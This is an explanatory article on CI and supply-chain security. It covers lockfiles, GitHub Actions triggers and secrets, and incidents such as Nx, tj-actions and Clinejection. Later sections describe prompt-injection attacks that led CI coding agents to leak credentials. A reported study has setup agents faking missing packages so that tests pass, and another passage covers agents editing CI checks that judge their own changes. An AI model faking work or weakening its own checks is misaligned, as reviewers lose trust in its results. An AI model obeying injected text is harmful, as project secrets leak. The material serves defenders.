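A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect ones, and usually a fingerprint of each download. If the shop has one and its CI job installs strictly from it, a malicious release published overnight doesn't get into the morning's build. The lockfile offers no protection when somebody adds or updates a package, because it then records whatever version the tool chose. It can also run to thousands of lines, which few reviewers read.

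Pinned versions also go out of date. *YUL* cites a study in which 81.5% of the systems examined had outdated dependencies, some of which will have known security flaws. Somebody has to update them regularly, and each update is another chance to install harmful code.

A waiting period makes updates safer by excluding releases less than, say, one to three days old, because most malicious versions are removed quickly. TanStack's were found in 20 minutes, Postman's were gone in six hours, and a one-day wait would have protected the Trigger.dev engineer. It would not have helped against the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

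Much malware detection doesn't depend on ordinary users, so malware could still be found even if all of them waited to install packages. The security vendors that installed the Mythos 5 package did so during the one hour it was online, and they had no reason to wait.

Waiting does more harm when the new release fixes a security flaw. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but proposes security updates immediately. *package manager trends* (2026) reports similar exceptions in the tools Renovate and Hex. A waiting period can also fail unnoticed. *this week in package management* (2026) reports that in the Nx compromise, a contributor had set one, but an old version of pnpm ignored it and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old.

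Support for a waiting period for new releases spread fast. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) counts five JavaScript tools that added one within six months, and a list by the programmer Simon Willison includes pip, which has had one since January 2026. *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, by mcollina, notes that pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default since version 11. npm leaves the wait off by default.

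| Package manager | Code from dependencies at install or build | Lockfile | Waiting period for new releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm | Off by default since July 2026 | Automatic | Available since February 2026, off by default |
| pnpm | Off by default since January 2025 | Automatic | One day by default since April 2026 |
| Deno | Off by default for npm packages | Automatic | Available since December 2025 |
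| pip | Runs when pip builds from source | Needs a separate step | Available since January 2026 |
| Cargo | Runs by default | Automatic | Only in the experimental "nightly" version as of September 2026 |

### Isolated and reproducible builds

All of these measures are meant to keep bad code out. An isolated build limits the damage if some gets in anyway, just as an isolated test job does. The team first downloads the packages with install scripts disabled, then builds in a container that has no secrets and no network connection. Even then, a hostile build script, unlike a hostile test, can tamper with the program it is building.

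Cutting off the network completely is safer than allowing a list of approved sites. The November version of Shai-Hulud uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which most development machines are allowed to contact. With no network, builds that download files partway through will fail, and somebody has to fix them or keep local copies of what they need.

Agents may respond to that kind of failure by faking the missing package. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave setup agents projects that needed a package they could not obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. In 16 runs of a system called SetupX with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus model, the agent wrote a fake replacement every time, and the tests passed. An explicit rule against this reduced it to 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that Matter built, a direct rule combined with a clear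 way to stop and report the problem prevented it in all 16 runs. These are small samples from a student project, but they suggest that a team restricting an agent's network access should also give it a way to ask for a missing package.

Reproducible builds can reveal tampering with the finished program. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Two parties can then build the program separately and compare the results. If the files differ, someone may have interfered with one of the machines. Making a build reproducible takes work because many builds record the date or list files in an unpredictable order. Neither npm nor PyPI requires packages to be reproducible.

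The comparison may not reveal a backdoor if both parties build from the same compromised source. Two people building xz from the infected release archive could have produced identical backdoored libraries. If one of them had built from the public repository instead, the libraries would have differed, because the repository lacked the line that activated the hidden code.

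## CI configuration files

The CI configuration sets many of the permissions that tests and build scripts have on a CI runner. So when the shop's agent adds a few lines to run its new test automatically, it is editing a file that helps determine how much could be stolen through a bad test.

Most of the public evidence about these files comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that 97% of agents' CI edits in 1,605 open-source projects were to GitHub Actions files. Attackers also concentrate on GitHub Actions. Datadog Security Labs attributes this to the service's direct access to source code, the secrets it often handles, and its close connection to building and deployment.

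### A workflow, line by line

GitHub calls a CI configuration file a workflow. The shop's might look like this:

```yaml
name: Tests
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - uses: example/start-database@v2
      - run: ./run-tests.sh
        env:
          PAYMENT_TEST_KEY: ${{ secrets.PAYMENT_TEST_KEY }}
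```

`name` is only a label for the results page. `on` gives the trigger, the event that starts the workflow. This workflow starts when somebody opens a pull request or adds code to one.

GitHub gives each job a temporary token for accessing the repository. The `permissions` line limits that token, which here can read the code but not change it. A workflow without this line uses the repository's default. That default has been read-only for new repositories since February 2023, but GitHub did not update existing ones, so in some older projects these workflows can still change the code.

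`runs-on` picks the runner, in this case a Linux machine supplied by GitHub.

Each `uses` line runs an action, a ready-made step that somebody has published. GitHub's own `actions/checkout` copies the repository's code onto the runner. `example/start-database` is an invented name for a third-party action that sets up a throwaway database. The action's code runs on the same machine as the tests.

The `@v2` at the end of that line is a tag, and the action's developer can move it to new code at any time. The shop would then run the new code without changing its own file. GitHub therefore advises pinning third-party actions to a full commit identifier, which always refers to the same version. But pinning also prevents a project from getting fixes automatically. When GitHub made older versions of `actions/checkout` safer in July 2026, projects that used a tag such as `@v4` got the change automatically,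 while pinned projects had to update.

`run` starts the tests, and the last two lines give them a secret, the key to a payment company's test system. GitHub stores the key separately and supplies it when the job runs. People who can read the workflow can't see the key, but `run-tests.sh` and every test it starts can read it.

A very small edit can give a workflow much more access. Changing `read` to `write` would let this job alter the repository. Adding `_target` to the end of the trigger would let pull requests from strangers start a job with access to the shop's secrets.

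### Triggers and secrets

People outside the shop can't write to its repository. To propose a change, they make their own copy, called a fork, and open a pull request from it. With the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the contributor's edited version of the workflow, but withholds the shop's secrets and makes the token read-only. Even someone who rewrites the whole workflow has little to steal, but any test that needs the payment key will fail.

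Some jobs can't work under those limits, such as a coverage report that depends on a private package registry (GitHub, 2026). The `pull_request_target` trigger exists for such jobs. It also responds to pull requests, but it gives the job the repository's own token, its secrets, and access to its cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. GitHub takes the workflow from the shared code, so the contributor can't edit the workflow.

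If a `pull_request_target` workflow downloads and runs a contributor's proposed code, a stranger's code runs with all of the job's rights. Developers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub says it has been the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), a workflow that needs neither secrets nor extra rights should use `pull_request` instead.

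A workflow can use `pull_request_target` safely. Deno's short *Lint PR title* workflow checks whether each pull request's title follows the project's naming rules. The workflow never downloads the contributor's code, and its token can only read pull requests. It does pass the token to a third-party action referenced by a movable tag, but the action's developer could do very little with the token.

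| Trigger | What starts the workflow | Version of the file that runs | Access to secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pull_request` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | The proposed version | Not from a fork. Yes from a branch in the same repository |
| `pull_request_target` | The same | The default branch's | Yes, even from a fork |
| `issue_comment` | Someone comments on an issue or pull request | The default branch's | Yes |
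| `push` | Someone with write access adds code | The version just added | Yes |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone with write access starts it by hand, or a program does | The version on the chosen branch | Yes |

Copilot works on branches inside the project's own repository, so the limits on forks don't apply to it. Once someone approves its CI run, the agent's code can use any secrets the workflow provides.

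The approval requirement applies to code that Copilot pushes under its own identity. If an agent on a developer's laptop pushes code with the developer's login, GitHub treats the push as the developer's own and starts the workflows immediately. A team that relies on the approval requirement should check which of its agents are covered.

GitHub (2021) introduced an approval step for workflow runs that human outsiders start from public forks. A common setting requires approval only for first-time contributors, so someone who has had one spelling correction merged can start later runs without it. Workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` always run without approval, which is one reason the trigger is so risky.

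### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, an attacker used a faulty workflow to steal the npm publishing token of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. Like Deno's, the workflow checked the titles of pull requests and ran on `pull_request_target`. But it printed each title by inserting it into a command, so the runner executed any commands the title contained.

According to the project's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces, Nx merged the workflow on the afternoon of August 21, and that evening somebody pointed out the flaw on X. The team saw the post the next day and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. A security scan they turned on a few minutes later found nothing critical. They did not see how the flaw could have exposed any secrets, because the title check didn't use any.

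However, the workflow was still on some older branches. At the time, GitHub ran `pull_request_target` workflows from whichever branch the pull request targeted. On August 24, the attacker opened a pull request, apparently against an outdated branch, and the deleted workflow ran again.

*S1ngularity*, the project's own postmortem by Strumpflohner, names three conditions that together let the attacker get the npm publishing token. The title check ran with the repository's rights and didn't sanitize the titles. The repository still used GitHub's old default, which gave the job's token write access. The team had also allowed the publishing workflow to be started by hand, so a program with a write token could start it too. The attacker used the title check's token to start the publishing workflow, which had the npm token, with an altered script.

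Nx had protected its main branch, so the attacker couldn't use the stolen repository token to change the code there, but didn't need to. In practice, the title check gave access to the secrets of any workflow it could start, and nobody could have learned this from reading the title check alone.

On August 26, the attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. Their install hook searched victims' computers for secrets and posted them in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. npm removed most of the packages after about four hours. Some victims had no projects that used Nx, but they had an Nx extension in their code editor. When the extension started, it installed the latest version of Nx to check the version number.

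Nx switched to trusted publishing, which leaves no npm token to steal, and a person must now confirm each release with a second login factor. The team also began requiring approval for workflow runs from all outside contributors and updated its old branches. GitHub Security Lab found two branches that still had the faulty workflow, but publishing already required the second factor, which would have limited the damage.

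Strumpflohner considers the critical mistake to be letting anyone who got into the repository publish to npm. That seems right, since projects will merge flawed workflows again. Neither the postmortem nor the advisory attributes this workflow to an AI tool, and people had been making the same mistake for years.

### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub later made several changes aimed at attacks like this one, though not all of them would have stopped it. Since December 8, 2025, GitHub has taken `pull_request_target` workflows only from the default branch, the main shared version of the code. Under that rule, Nx's first fix would have been enough.

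GitHub also changed how it protects secrets that a team has reserved for certain branches. It used to check the branch the pull request came from, whose name an outsider can choose, but now checks the branch the job is running on.

In June 2026, GitHub made `actions/checkout` refuse to download a fork's code in the setups that attackers most often abuse. A project can opt out only by adding a setting with "unsafe" in its name, which reviewers and scanners can easily spot. GitHub acknowledges that the change doesn't cover workflows that download code in other ways or start from an issue comment. The change wouldn't have helped Nx either, because the attacker's commands were in a title.

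The same month, GitHub limited less trusted workflows to read-only access to the shared cache. GitHub says attackers had been planting files there for more privileged jobs, such as releases, to pick up later.

Central rules about who and what may start a workflow would probably have stopped the Nx attack. GitHub (2026) announced such rules in March and released a preview in June. By default, anyone who can write to a repository can start its workflows. Administrators can now limit this to certain people, roles or apps, including Copilot, and can ban `pull_request_target` throughout an organization. They can also see what a rule would block before enforcing it. If Nx had banned that trigger or let only its maintainers start workflows by hand, it would have blocked the attacker. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes the rules as still in preview and subject to change.

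Since July 2026, GitHub has held any public-repository workflow run that it identifies as potentially malicious. GitHub (2026) introduced the hold because attackers were using stolen credentials to add malicious workflows. Someone with write access has to approve the run while logged in to the website, so a stolen token alone shouldn't be enough to start it. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks for or how many false alarms it expects. Maintainers therefore can't tell how reliably the hold catches malicious runs.

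### When a change edits its own checks

These measures all address what a workflow can access. They do little about circular verification, Soualhi and Suleiman's term for when a change passes checks that the same change modified.

An edit to a CI workflow can make a green check misleading even when no one is acting in bad faith. Suppose the shop's test suite has become slow and the CI job keeps timing out. The agent edits the workflow to run only the tests for orders, because its change is about orders. The job finishes and the check turns green. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that the whole suite passed, as it did last week, when the tests for refunds may be failing. After the merge, the refund tests stop running for everybody else's changes too.

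An attacker could do the same on purpose. Soualhi and Suleiman connect circular verification to poisoned pipeline execution, in which someone changes a workflow so that the runner executes their code.

GitHub's two main triggers each have a drawback. With `pull_request`, a contributor's edits to the workflow take effect immediately, so a change can weaken its own checks. With `pull_request_target`, the checks come from the shared code and the contributor can't change them, but the job has access to secrets, so it shouldn't run the contributor's code. A team that wants to run its established tests on new code without exposing secrets has to set that up itself.

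GitHub's new rules on who can start workflows don't stop an agent with that permission from removing a check and then passing. The rules restrict runs based on who started them and what event triggered them. GitHub (2026) presents them as closing a gap, because a workflow used to run from the file in the commit that triggered it, and an attacker with access to the repository could modify that file.

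A simple remedy is for the shop to review and merge the workflow edit first, then test the new order code in a separate pull request that doesn't change the workflow. The first pull request would still run its own version of the checks, but it would be short and easier to review. It also helps to compare the CI output with an earlier run and investigate any large drop in the number of tests, such as from 412 to 37.

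### How agents' CI changes have fared

Ghaleb's data come from a collection of pull requests by five agents, last updated in October 2025. The study's headline number, 8,031, is the number of pull requests that touched any YAML file. YAML is a text format for settings, and many YAML files are unrelated to CI. YAML files of all kinds make up 3.25% of the agents' file changes, though the abstract gives this as the share for CI files. CI files account for 7,817 of the 711,923 changes, or about 1.1%. About 7% of pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) edited CI configuration.

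Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests with CI changes and 71.80% of those without. This small gap may not reflect how reviewers feel about CI changes, since it is probably due in part to which agents make them. Three of the five agents had their CI changes merged more often than their other work: Copilot (59% against 41%), Devin (63% against 53%) and Claude Code, whose difference was small and not statistically significant. OpenAI's Codex had the highest merge rates and was the least likely to edit YAML, which raises the average for pull requests without CI changes.

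Ghaleb also compared 99,930 CI runs. The runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code.

That conclusion is fair if "reliable" means that the workflow runs. But a job can succeed while giving every step more permissions than it needs, so the conclusion isn't evidence about security. Nx's title check presumably succeeded on ordinary pull requests. The measurement is also open to circular verification, because an agent that edits CI files can change the checks used to judge its work. Copilot, Cursor and Devin had significantly higher success rates when they edited CI files, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Ghaleb suggests that the agents took more care over these changes, tested them more, or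 made simpler ones. Some of the edits may instead have made the checks easier to pass, and success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Soualhi and Suleiman asked a different question, which was whether anybody looked at the changes. They used 26,999 merged pull requests from two collections, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. The second includes 2,574 by people. To sort the files, they applied four rules in order, and the first rule that fit decided the category:

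1. Files that are clearly infrastructure wherever they sit, such as GitHub workflows.
2. Tests.
3. Files that count as infrastructure because of their folder, such as a script in a tools folder.
4. Application code and settings, with documentation and similar files set aside as maintenance.

The order keeps a script that only supports the tests from counting as infrastructure.

They then compared pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure with ones that changed application code but not infrastructure. Mixed changes tend to be bigger, which would make a direct comparison misleading, so they paired each mixed pull request with one without infrastructure changes by the same agent, in the same kind of language and the same part of a project. The two also had to touch a similar number of application files, and either both or neither had to include tests. About a third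 of the mixed pull requests had no suitable match, which left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. They matched the human-written changes in much the same way.

The table shows how many pull requests in each group were silent merges.

| Group | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
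| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In AIDev, adding infrastructure made a silent merge slightly less likely (p = 0.015). In MOSAIC-3M, it seemed to make one more likely, but the difference was 45 pull requests against 34 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Soualhi and Suleiman take the disagreement to mean that agents' infrastructure changes don't reliably get extra scrutiny. They may be right, but with 80 pairs, the MOSAIC-3M result could also be noise. It is clearer that silent merges were common in both collections, where around half of agents' infrastructure changes were merged without any comment from anyone else, compared with a fifth of people's.

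Changes took much longer when people got involved. In AIDev, mixed pull requests took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, against 3.5 hours for the pull requests they were paired with. The median difference within a pair was only about 50 minutes, so the usual delay was much smaller than the gap between those medians suggests. CI edits were associated with the longest delays. Silent merges typically took under 31 minutes. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

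One explanation for the silent merges is that maintainers were using agents to do their own work and saw no need to comment on it. To test this, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, covering all kinds of changes and not just CI, from contributors with no formal connection to the project. Someone other than the author reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agent-written ones. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review were 64% lower for an agent's pull request (odds ratio 0.363). The probability of a review was about 19 percentage points lower.

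This doesn't fully rule out the explanation. Some agents open pull requests under their own accounts, which may have no formal connection to a project even if one of its maintainers assigned the task. That maintainer might have followed the agent's work closely and then merged it without commenting.

These results have other limitations. The pull requests date from June and July 2025, and by early 2026 projects were reviewing a much larger share of agents' work. The data include only merged changes, so they omit bad workflow edits that reviewers rejected. AIDev was missing the file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests. The matched comparison leaves out pull requests that changed only infrastructure, and about a quarter of the mixed ones didn't touch CI files, so the silent merge rate for CI edits alone could be higher or lower.

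### Whether every CI change needs a reviewer

Ghaleb thinks most CI changes may not need extra scrutiny, and suggests automated validation and tools that highlight the risks of particular agents. Soualhi and Suleiman want automatic merging turned off for changes to a workflow folder, and want at least one person other than the author to approve each change. A path rule can enforce the approval requirement.

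Their evidence doesn't conflict, because a workflow can run successfully even if nobody has checked what it can access. But the case for making review mandatory is stronger, because a team can learn little from success rates about the rare change that exposes a secret, which is the change it most needs to catch. Review also adds little work if only about 7% of agents' pull requests touch CI, although a busy team will notice the delays.

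The Nx case suggests that mandatory review can miss a dangerous workflow. Strumpflohner says the project already required at least one designated owner to approve every pull request, so an owner had presumably approved the faulty workflow. The team had missed GitHub's warning about the rights that come with `pull_request_target`. A second approval wouldn't have helped much if that reviewer hadn't known about the warning either.

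A scanner might have caught the flaw in Nx's workflow. CodeQL, GitHub's scanning tool, can identify vulnerabilities in workflows and is free for public repositories. Nx turned it on the day after merging the faulty workflow and expects it to catch similar flaws before they are merged.

A `permissions` line would have limited the attack even if the reviewers and the scanner had both missed the flaw. If the workflow's token could only read pull requests, like the one in Deno's title check, the attacker could still have run commands on the runner. But they could not have used that token to start the publishing workflow and get the npm token.

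## How secrets leak from CI jobs

A `permissions` line limits only the temporary token that GitHub issues to each job. It does not affect secrets the team has stored, such as the shop's payment test key.

### From the store to the job

GitHub stores secrets at three levels. Many repositories can share an organization secret, while a repository secret serves only one. An environment secret belongs to a named deployment target within a repository, such as "production". GitHub's *Secrets* explains that GitHub Actions can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. The shop's test workflow includes no stored secret except the payment test key, so it could not read a stored publishing key.

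That rule does little to stop people who can edit the workflow. GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can in effect read all the secrets configured there, by adding a secret's name to a workflow and running it. An agent that pushes code with a developer's login can do the same.

Environment secrets can have stronger protection than organization or repository secrets. GitHub's *Secrets reference* says that GitHub reads organization and repository secrets when a run is queued, but reads environment secrets only when a job that uses the environment starts. A team can require a person to approve the job before it can access the environment's secrets.

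### Which steps can read a secret

The shop's workflow gives the payment key to its last step as an environment variable. This is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts, so the packages that the tests load can read the key too.

The earlier steps don't receive the variable, but they run on the same machine. GitHub clears from memory any secrets the workflow doesn't reference. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that a determined attacker can still harvest the secrets it does reference, along with the job's token. If the third-party action that sets up the shop's database were hostile, the shop should assume it could get the payment key too.

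Separate jobs protect secrets better than separate steps, at least on GitHub's own runners, where each job gets a clean virtual machine. A company's own runners may not be wiped between jobs, so hostile code from one job can affect the next. GitHub says public repositories should almost never use such runners, because anyone can open a pull request.

### How secrets get out

The simplest way for a secret to leak is through the job's log, which records whatever the steps print. GitHub blanks out secrets it recognizes in the log, but it largely looks for the exact value, so it can miss a secret that a program has encoded or that is part of a larger block of data. GitHub describes this redaction as a guard against accidents, not "a true security boundary." Anyone who can read a repository can read its logs, so a secret leaked in a public project's log is visible to everyone.

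A job can also leak a secret by posting it in a comment, if its token allows that, or by including it in a file that it publishes. Shai-Hulud published secrets in public repositories. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. For example, a carelessly written build script could copy a settings file containing a key into the finished package.

Leaks over the network are less visible to the public. GitHub's runners block some known malicious sites, but according to Stephane Robert's blog, they can often reach the internet freely. A hostile program can then send a secret straight to its author's server.

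Caches usually help an attacker reach a secret in the first place. If a release job loads a file that an attacker planted in the cache, the attacker's code can read the job's secrets, but it still needs another way to send them out.

### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, attackers exposed secrets from many projects through workflow logs. They took over tj-actions/changed-files, a third-party action that lists the files changed in a pull request or commit, and moved several of its version tags to a malicious commit. Projects that used one of those tags ran the malicious code, which wrote their secrets into the logs. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* dates the exposure to March 14 and 15.

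CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. The maintainers fixed the action in version 46.0.1. On March 18, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to GitHub's advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. SC Media reported this figure as the number of repositories whose secrets leaked, but the advisory does not give that number.

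The true number must be smaller, because a repository had to run the altered action during those two days in a job that had a secret, and outsiders could read the log only if the repository was public. If the only secret was GitHub's temporary token, that token expired when the job ended. The advisory still told users to replace any secret that might have been exposed, which is sensible because it is hard to prove that nobody copied a public log.

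The maintainers revoked the personal access token involved, changed their password, added a passkey and reduced permissions. They also said they would stop using personal access tokens in all their projects. A job that uses such a token acts on behalf of a person, often with access to every repository that person can use. GitHub ranks these tokens near the bottom of its list of ways for a workflow to access a repository, well below the job's own token, and advises teams never to use the older "classic" type.

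Projects that had pinned the action to a full commit identifier before the attack would have kept running the old code. But actions pinned this way miss updates, and GitHub's Dependabot doesn't send vulnerability alerts for them, so a team may not learn that its version is unsafe.

### Agents that read strangers' text

An AI agent inside a CI job may let an outsider gain access by writing a comment, whereas the tj-actions attackers had to take over a popular action. Projects use these agents to review pull requests, sort bug reports and answer questions, so the agents have to read text from strangers. The agents also run with the job's tools and may be able to read its secrets. If prompt injection succeeds, the stranger gains some of the job's permissions.

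Nx's faulty title check also mishandled a stranger's text, but developers can dependably fix that kind of flaw by following GitHub's guidance and passing the title to the command as plain data, which the runner never executes. Language models have no equally dependable fix, because they receive both the developer's instructions and the stranger's title as text. Microsoft notes that most of these agents come with filters and instructions to keep the two apart, but that these safeguards can fail.

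*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in real GitHub workflows. Each provider's tools were susceptible to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to new GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that users post. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the runner.

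The workflow had only two secrets: a token that could read the code and edit issues, and an Anthropic API key, which lets a program use an Anthropic account. But it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night, as Adnan Khan (2026) pointed out in *Clinejection*. An outsider who got Claude to run a command could use the cache to get code into that job, which had publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension stores.

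Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but that didn't protect the tokens it used for nightly releases. Those tokens could also publish production releases, because the extension stores tie a token to a publisher and Cline used the same npm package for test and production versions.

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

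On February 17, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Its only change was an install hook that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The incident didn't affect the editor extensions. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But whoever had the token could have used it to publish malware instead.

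Khan could not confirm how the token got out, but found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 and considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in.

Cline acknowledged that its response to Khan's report had been unacceptably slow. It removed the agent workflows and stopped using caches in its publishing jobs. According to GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), Cline also revoked the right token and now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials. Plate advises other projects to disable publishing with old tokens as well, since setting up short-lived credentials doesn't revoke them.

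### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (April 2026) describes a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan, a security engineer, tested two of the three with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. In all three tools, text in a pull request, issue or comment led the agent to reveal credentials on GitHub itself. An attacker could obtain API keys, GitHub tokens and any other secret the workflow had made available to the job.

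These were demonstrations, and Guan doesn't describe any real thefts. GitHub also withholds secrets from forks' pull requests by default, so Anthropic's review tool was exposed only in projects that had made secrets available. The Copilot attack required someone to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, although that person could not see the malicious part on the web page.

Copilot had three protections that the other tools lacked. GitHub kept sensitive values out of the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's commits for secrets and put the agent behind a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall has to let the agent deliver its work to GitHub, and the credentials left through the same connection.

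All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes were limited. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and blocked the one command Guan had used. Guan objected that other commands could do the same, and recommended giving the agent only the tools it needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google added instructions to its agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then called the flaw an architectural limitation that it was working to reduce. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500.

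When *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported the flaws, none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned an official vulnerability number. Guan knew of users who had pinned a vulnerable version, and without an advisory they might never learn that it was vulnerable.

### The claude-code-action flaws

Cline had built its issue workflow on claude-code-action, Anthropic's action for running Claude in CI. By default, the action can change a repository's code and workflow files, so it is supposed to respond only to people with write access. RyotaK (2026) reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the access check let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create, regardless of the app's permissions.

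Anthropic used the action in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed its code there and reached the many projects that depended on it. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the vulnerability on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

RyotaK also found that an example workflow from Anthropic let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this setting was risky, but many projects had copied the example. RyotaK writes that attackers were already exploiting variants of this misconfiguration, and cites Cline as an example. Nobody has reported that the flaw in the permission check was exploited.

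Anthropic worked on related problems until April, as RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. The company stopped posting a public summary of each run by default, removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and made the action ignore comments and issues edited after the run begins. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting strangers start the agent.

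Microsoft found another gap that spring. Anthropic had protected secrets from the commands that Claude ran, but not from Claude's tool for reading files. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers used that tool to get the workflow's Anthropic API key. They reported the gap on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on May 5. Microsoft had started looking after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, but it doesn't report any theft through this gap.

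The fixes blocked particular routes to the secrets but left the secrets in the job. Microsoft recommends a broader limit, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow with an AI agent should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is hard to follow strictly. An agent that answers strangers' bug reports has to read their text and post replies, and it needs an API key to use its model. To comply, the team would have to keep that key somewhere the agent can't read it.

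### What the safeguards limit and cost

Requiring approval before a run can stop hostile text as well as hostile code, but contributors have to wait and a maintainer has to read each request. Anthropic recommends this setting for its review tool, but it applies to pull requests from forks, so it would not have covered Cline's agent, which started from an issue. GitHub's rules on who can start workflows can cover more triggers and are now out of preview. Approvers still can't judge text that is hidden on the web page, as the Copilot demonstration showed.

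A team can run untrusted code, such as its tests, in a separate job without secrets, but this complicates the workflow and sometimes requires a second build. The separation fails if the untrusted code can write to a cache that the release job uses. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a read-only limit that covers only events that people without write access can trigger. Khan would keep caches out of publishing jobs altogether because they save only a few minutes.

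If a team stores its publishing key in an environment that requires approval, the release job can't get the key until someone approves it. That works for a weekly release but is awkward for one that runs at two in the morning. The approval step also protects only the copy of the key in that environment. At Cline, a job that ran without approval had tokens that could also publish.

Read-only tokens add little work beyond a few extra lines for jobs that need to write. Even write permissions that seem minor can be dangerous. RyotaK showed that permission to edit issues could be enough to change a trusted person's request before another agent read it.

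Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to send a secret to an unknown server. GitHub (2026) included enforceable network limits for its runners in its March roadmap. As in an isolated build, jobs that need a blocked site will fail. Secrets can still leak through logs, comments and commits, because a CI job almost always needs access to GitHub.

A CI job can use short-lived credentials instead of a stored key, as in npm's trusted publishing. The job proves its identity to a cloud provider or package registry, which returns a credential that soon expires. The service has to support this, and someone has to set it up. It doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the job. In RyotaK's demonstration, the most valuable data an attacker could reach was the data needed to prove the job's identity, because the attacker could exchange it for a token with write access.

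### The same leak with two kinds of credential

Suppose the shop publishes its order-tracking tool on npm through a job that runs at 2:00 every night. On Monday, the job loads a poisoned file from the cache, and the file sends the publishing credential to an attacker. The shop finds and removes the file on Wednesday morning. The table compares a stored key that expires in two months with a credential that lasts 15 minutes.

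| Time | Stored key | 15-minute credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 2:00 | The attacker can publish | The attacker can publish |
| Monday, 2:15 | The attacker can still publish | The credential has expired |
| Tuesday, 2:00 | The attacker can still publish | The poisoned file can steal a new one, good for another 15 minutes |
| Wednesday, 9:00, after the cleanup | The attacker can publish until the shop revokes the key | The attacker has no access, and there is nothing to revoke |
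| The following week | The attacker can publish if the shop revoked the wrong key | The attacker has no access |

Like the stored key, Cline's npm token remained valid after it was exposed. Because the company made a mistake in revoking the token, someone could still publish with it eight days after the faulty workflow was removed. That mistake would not have mattered if the token had lasted only 15 minutes.

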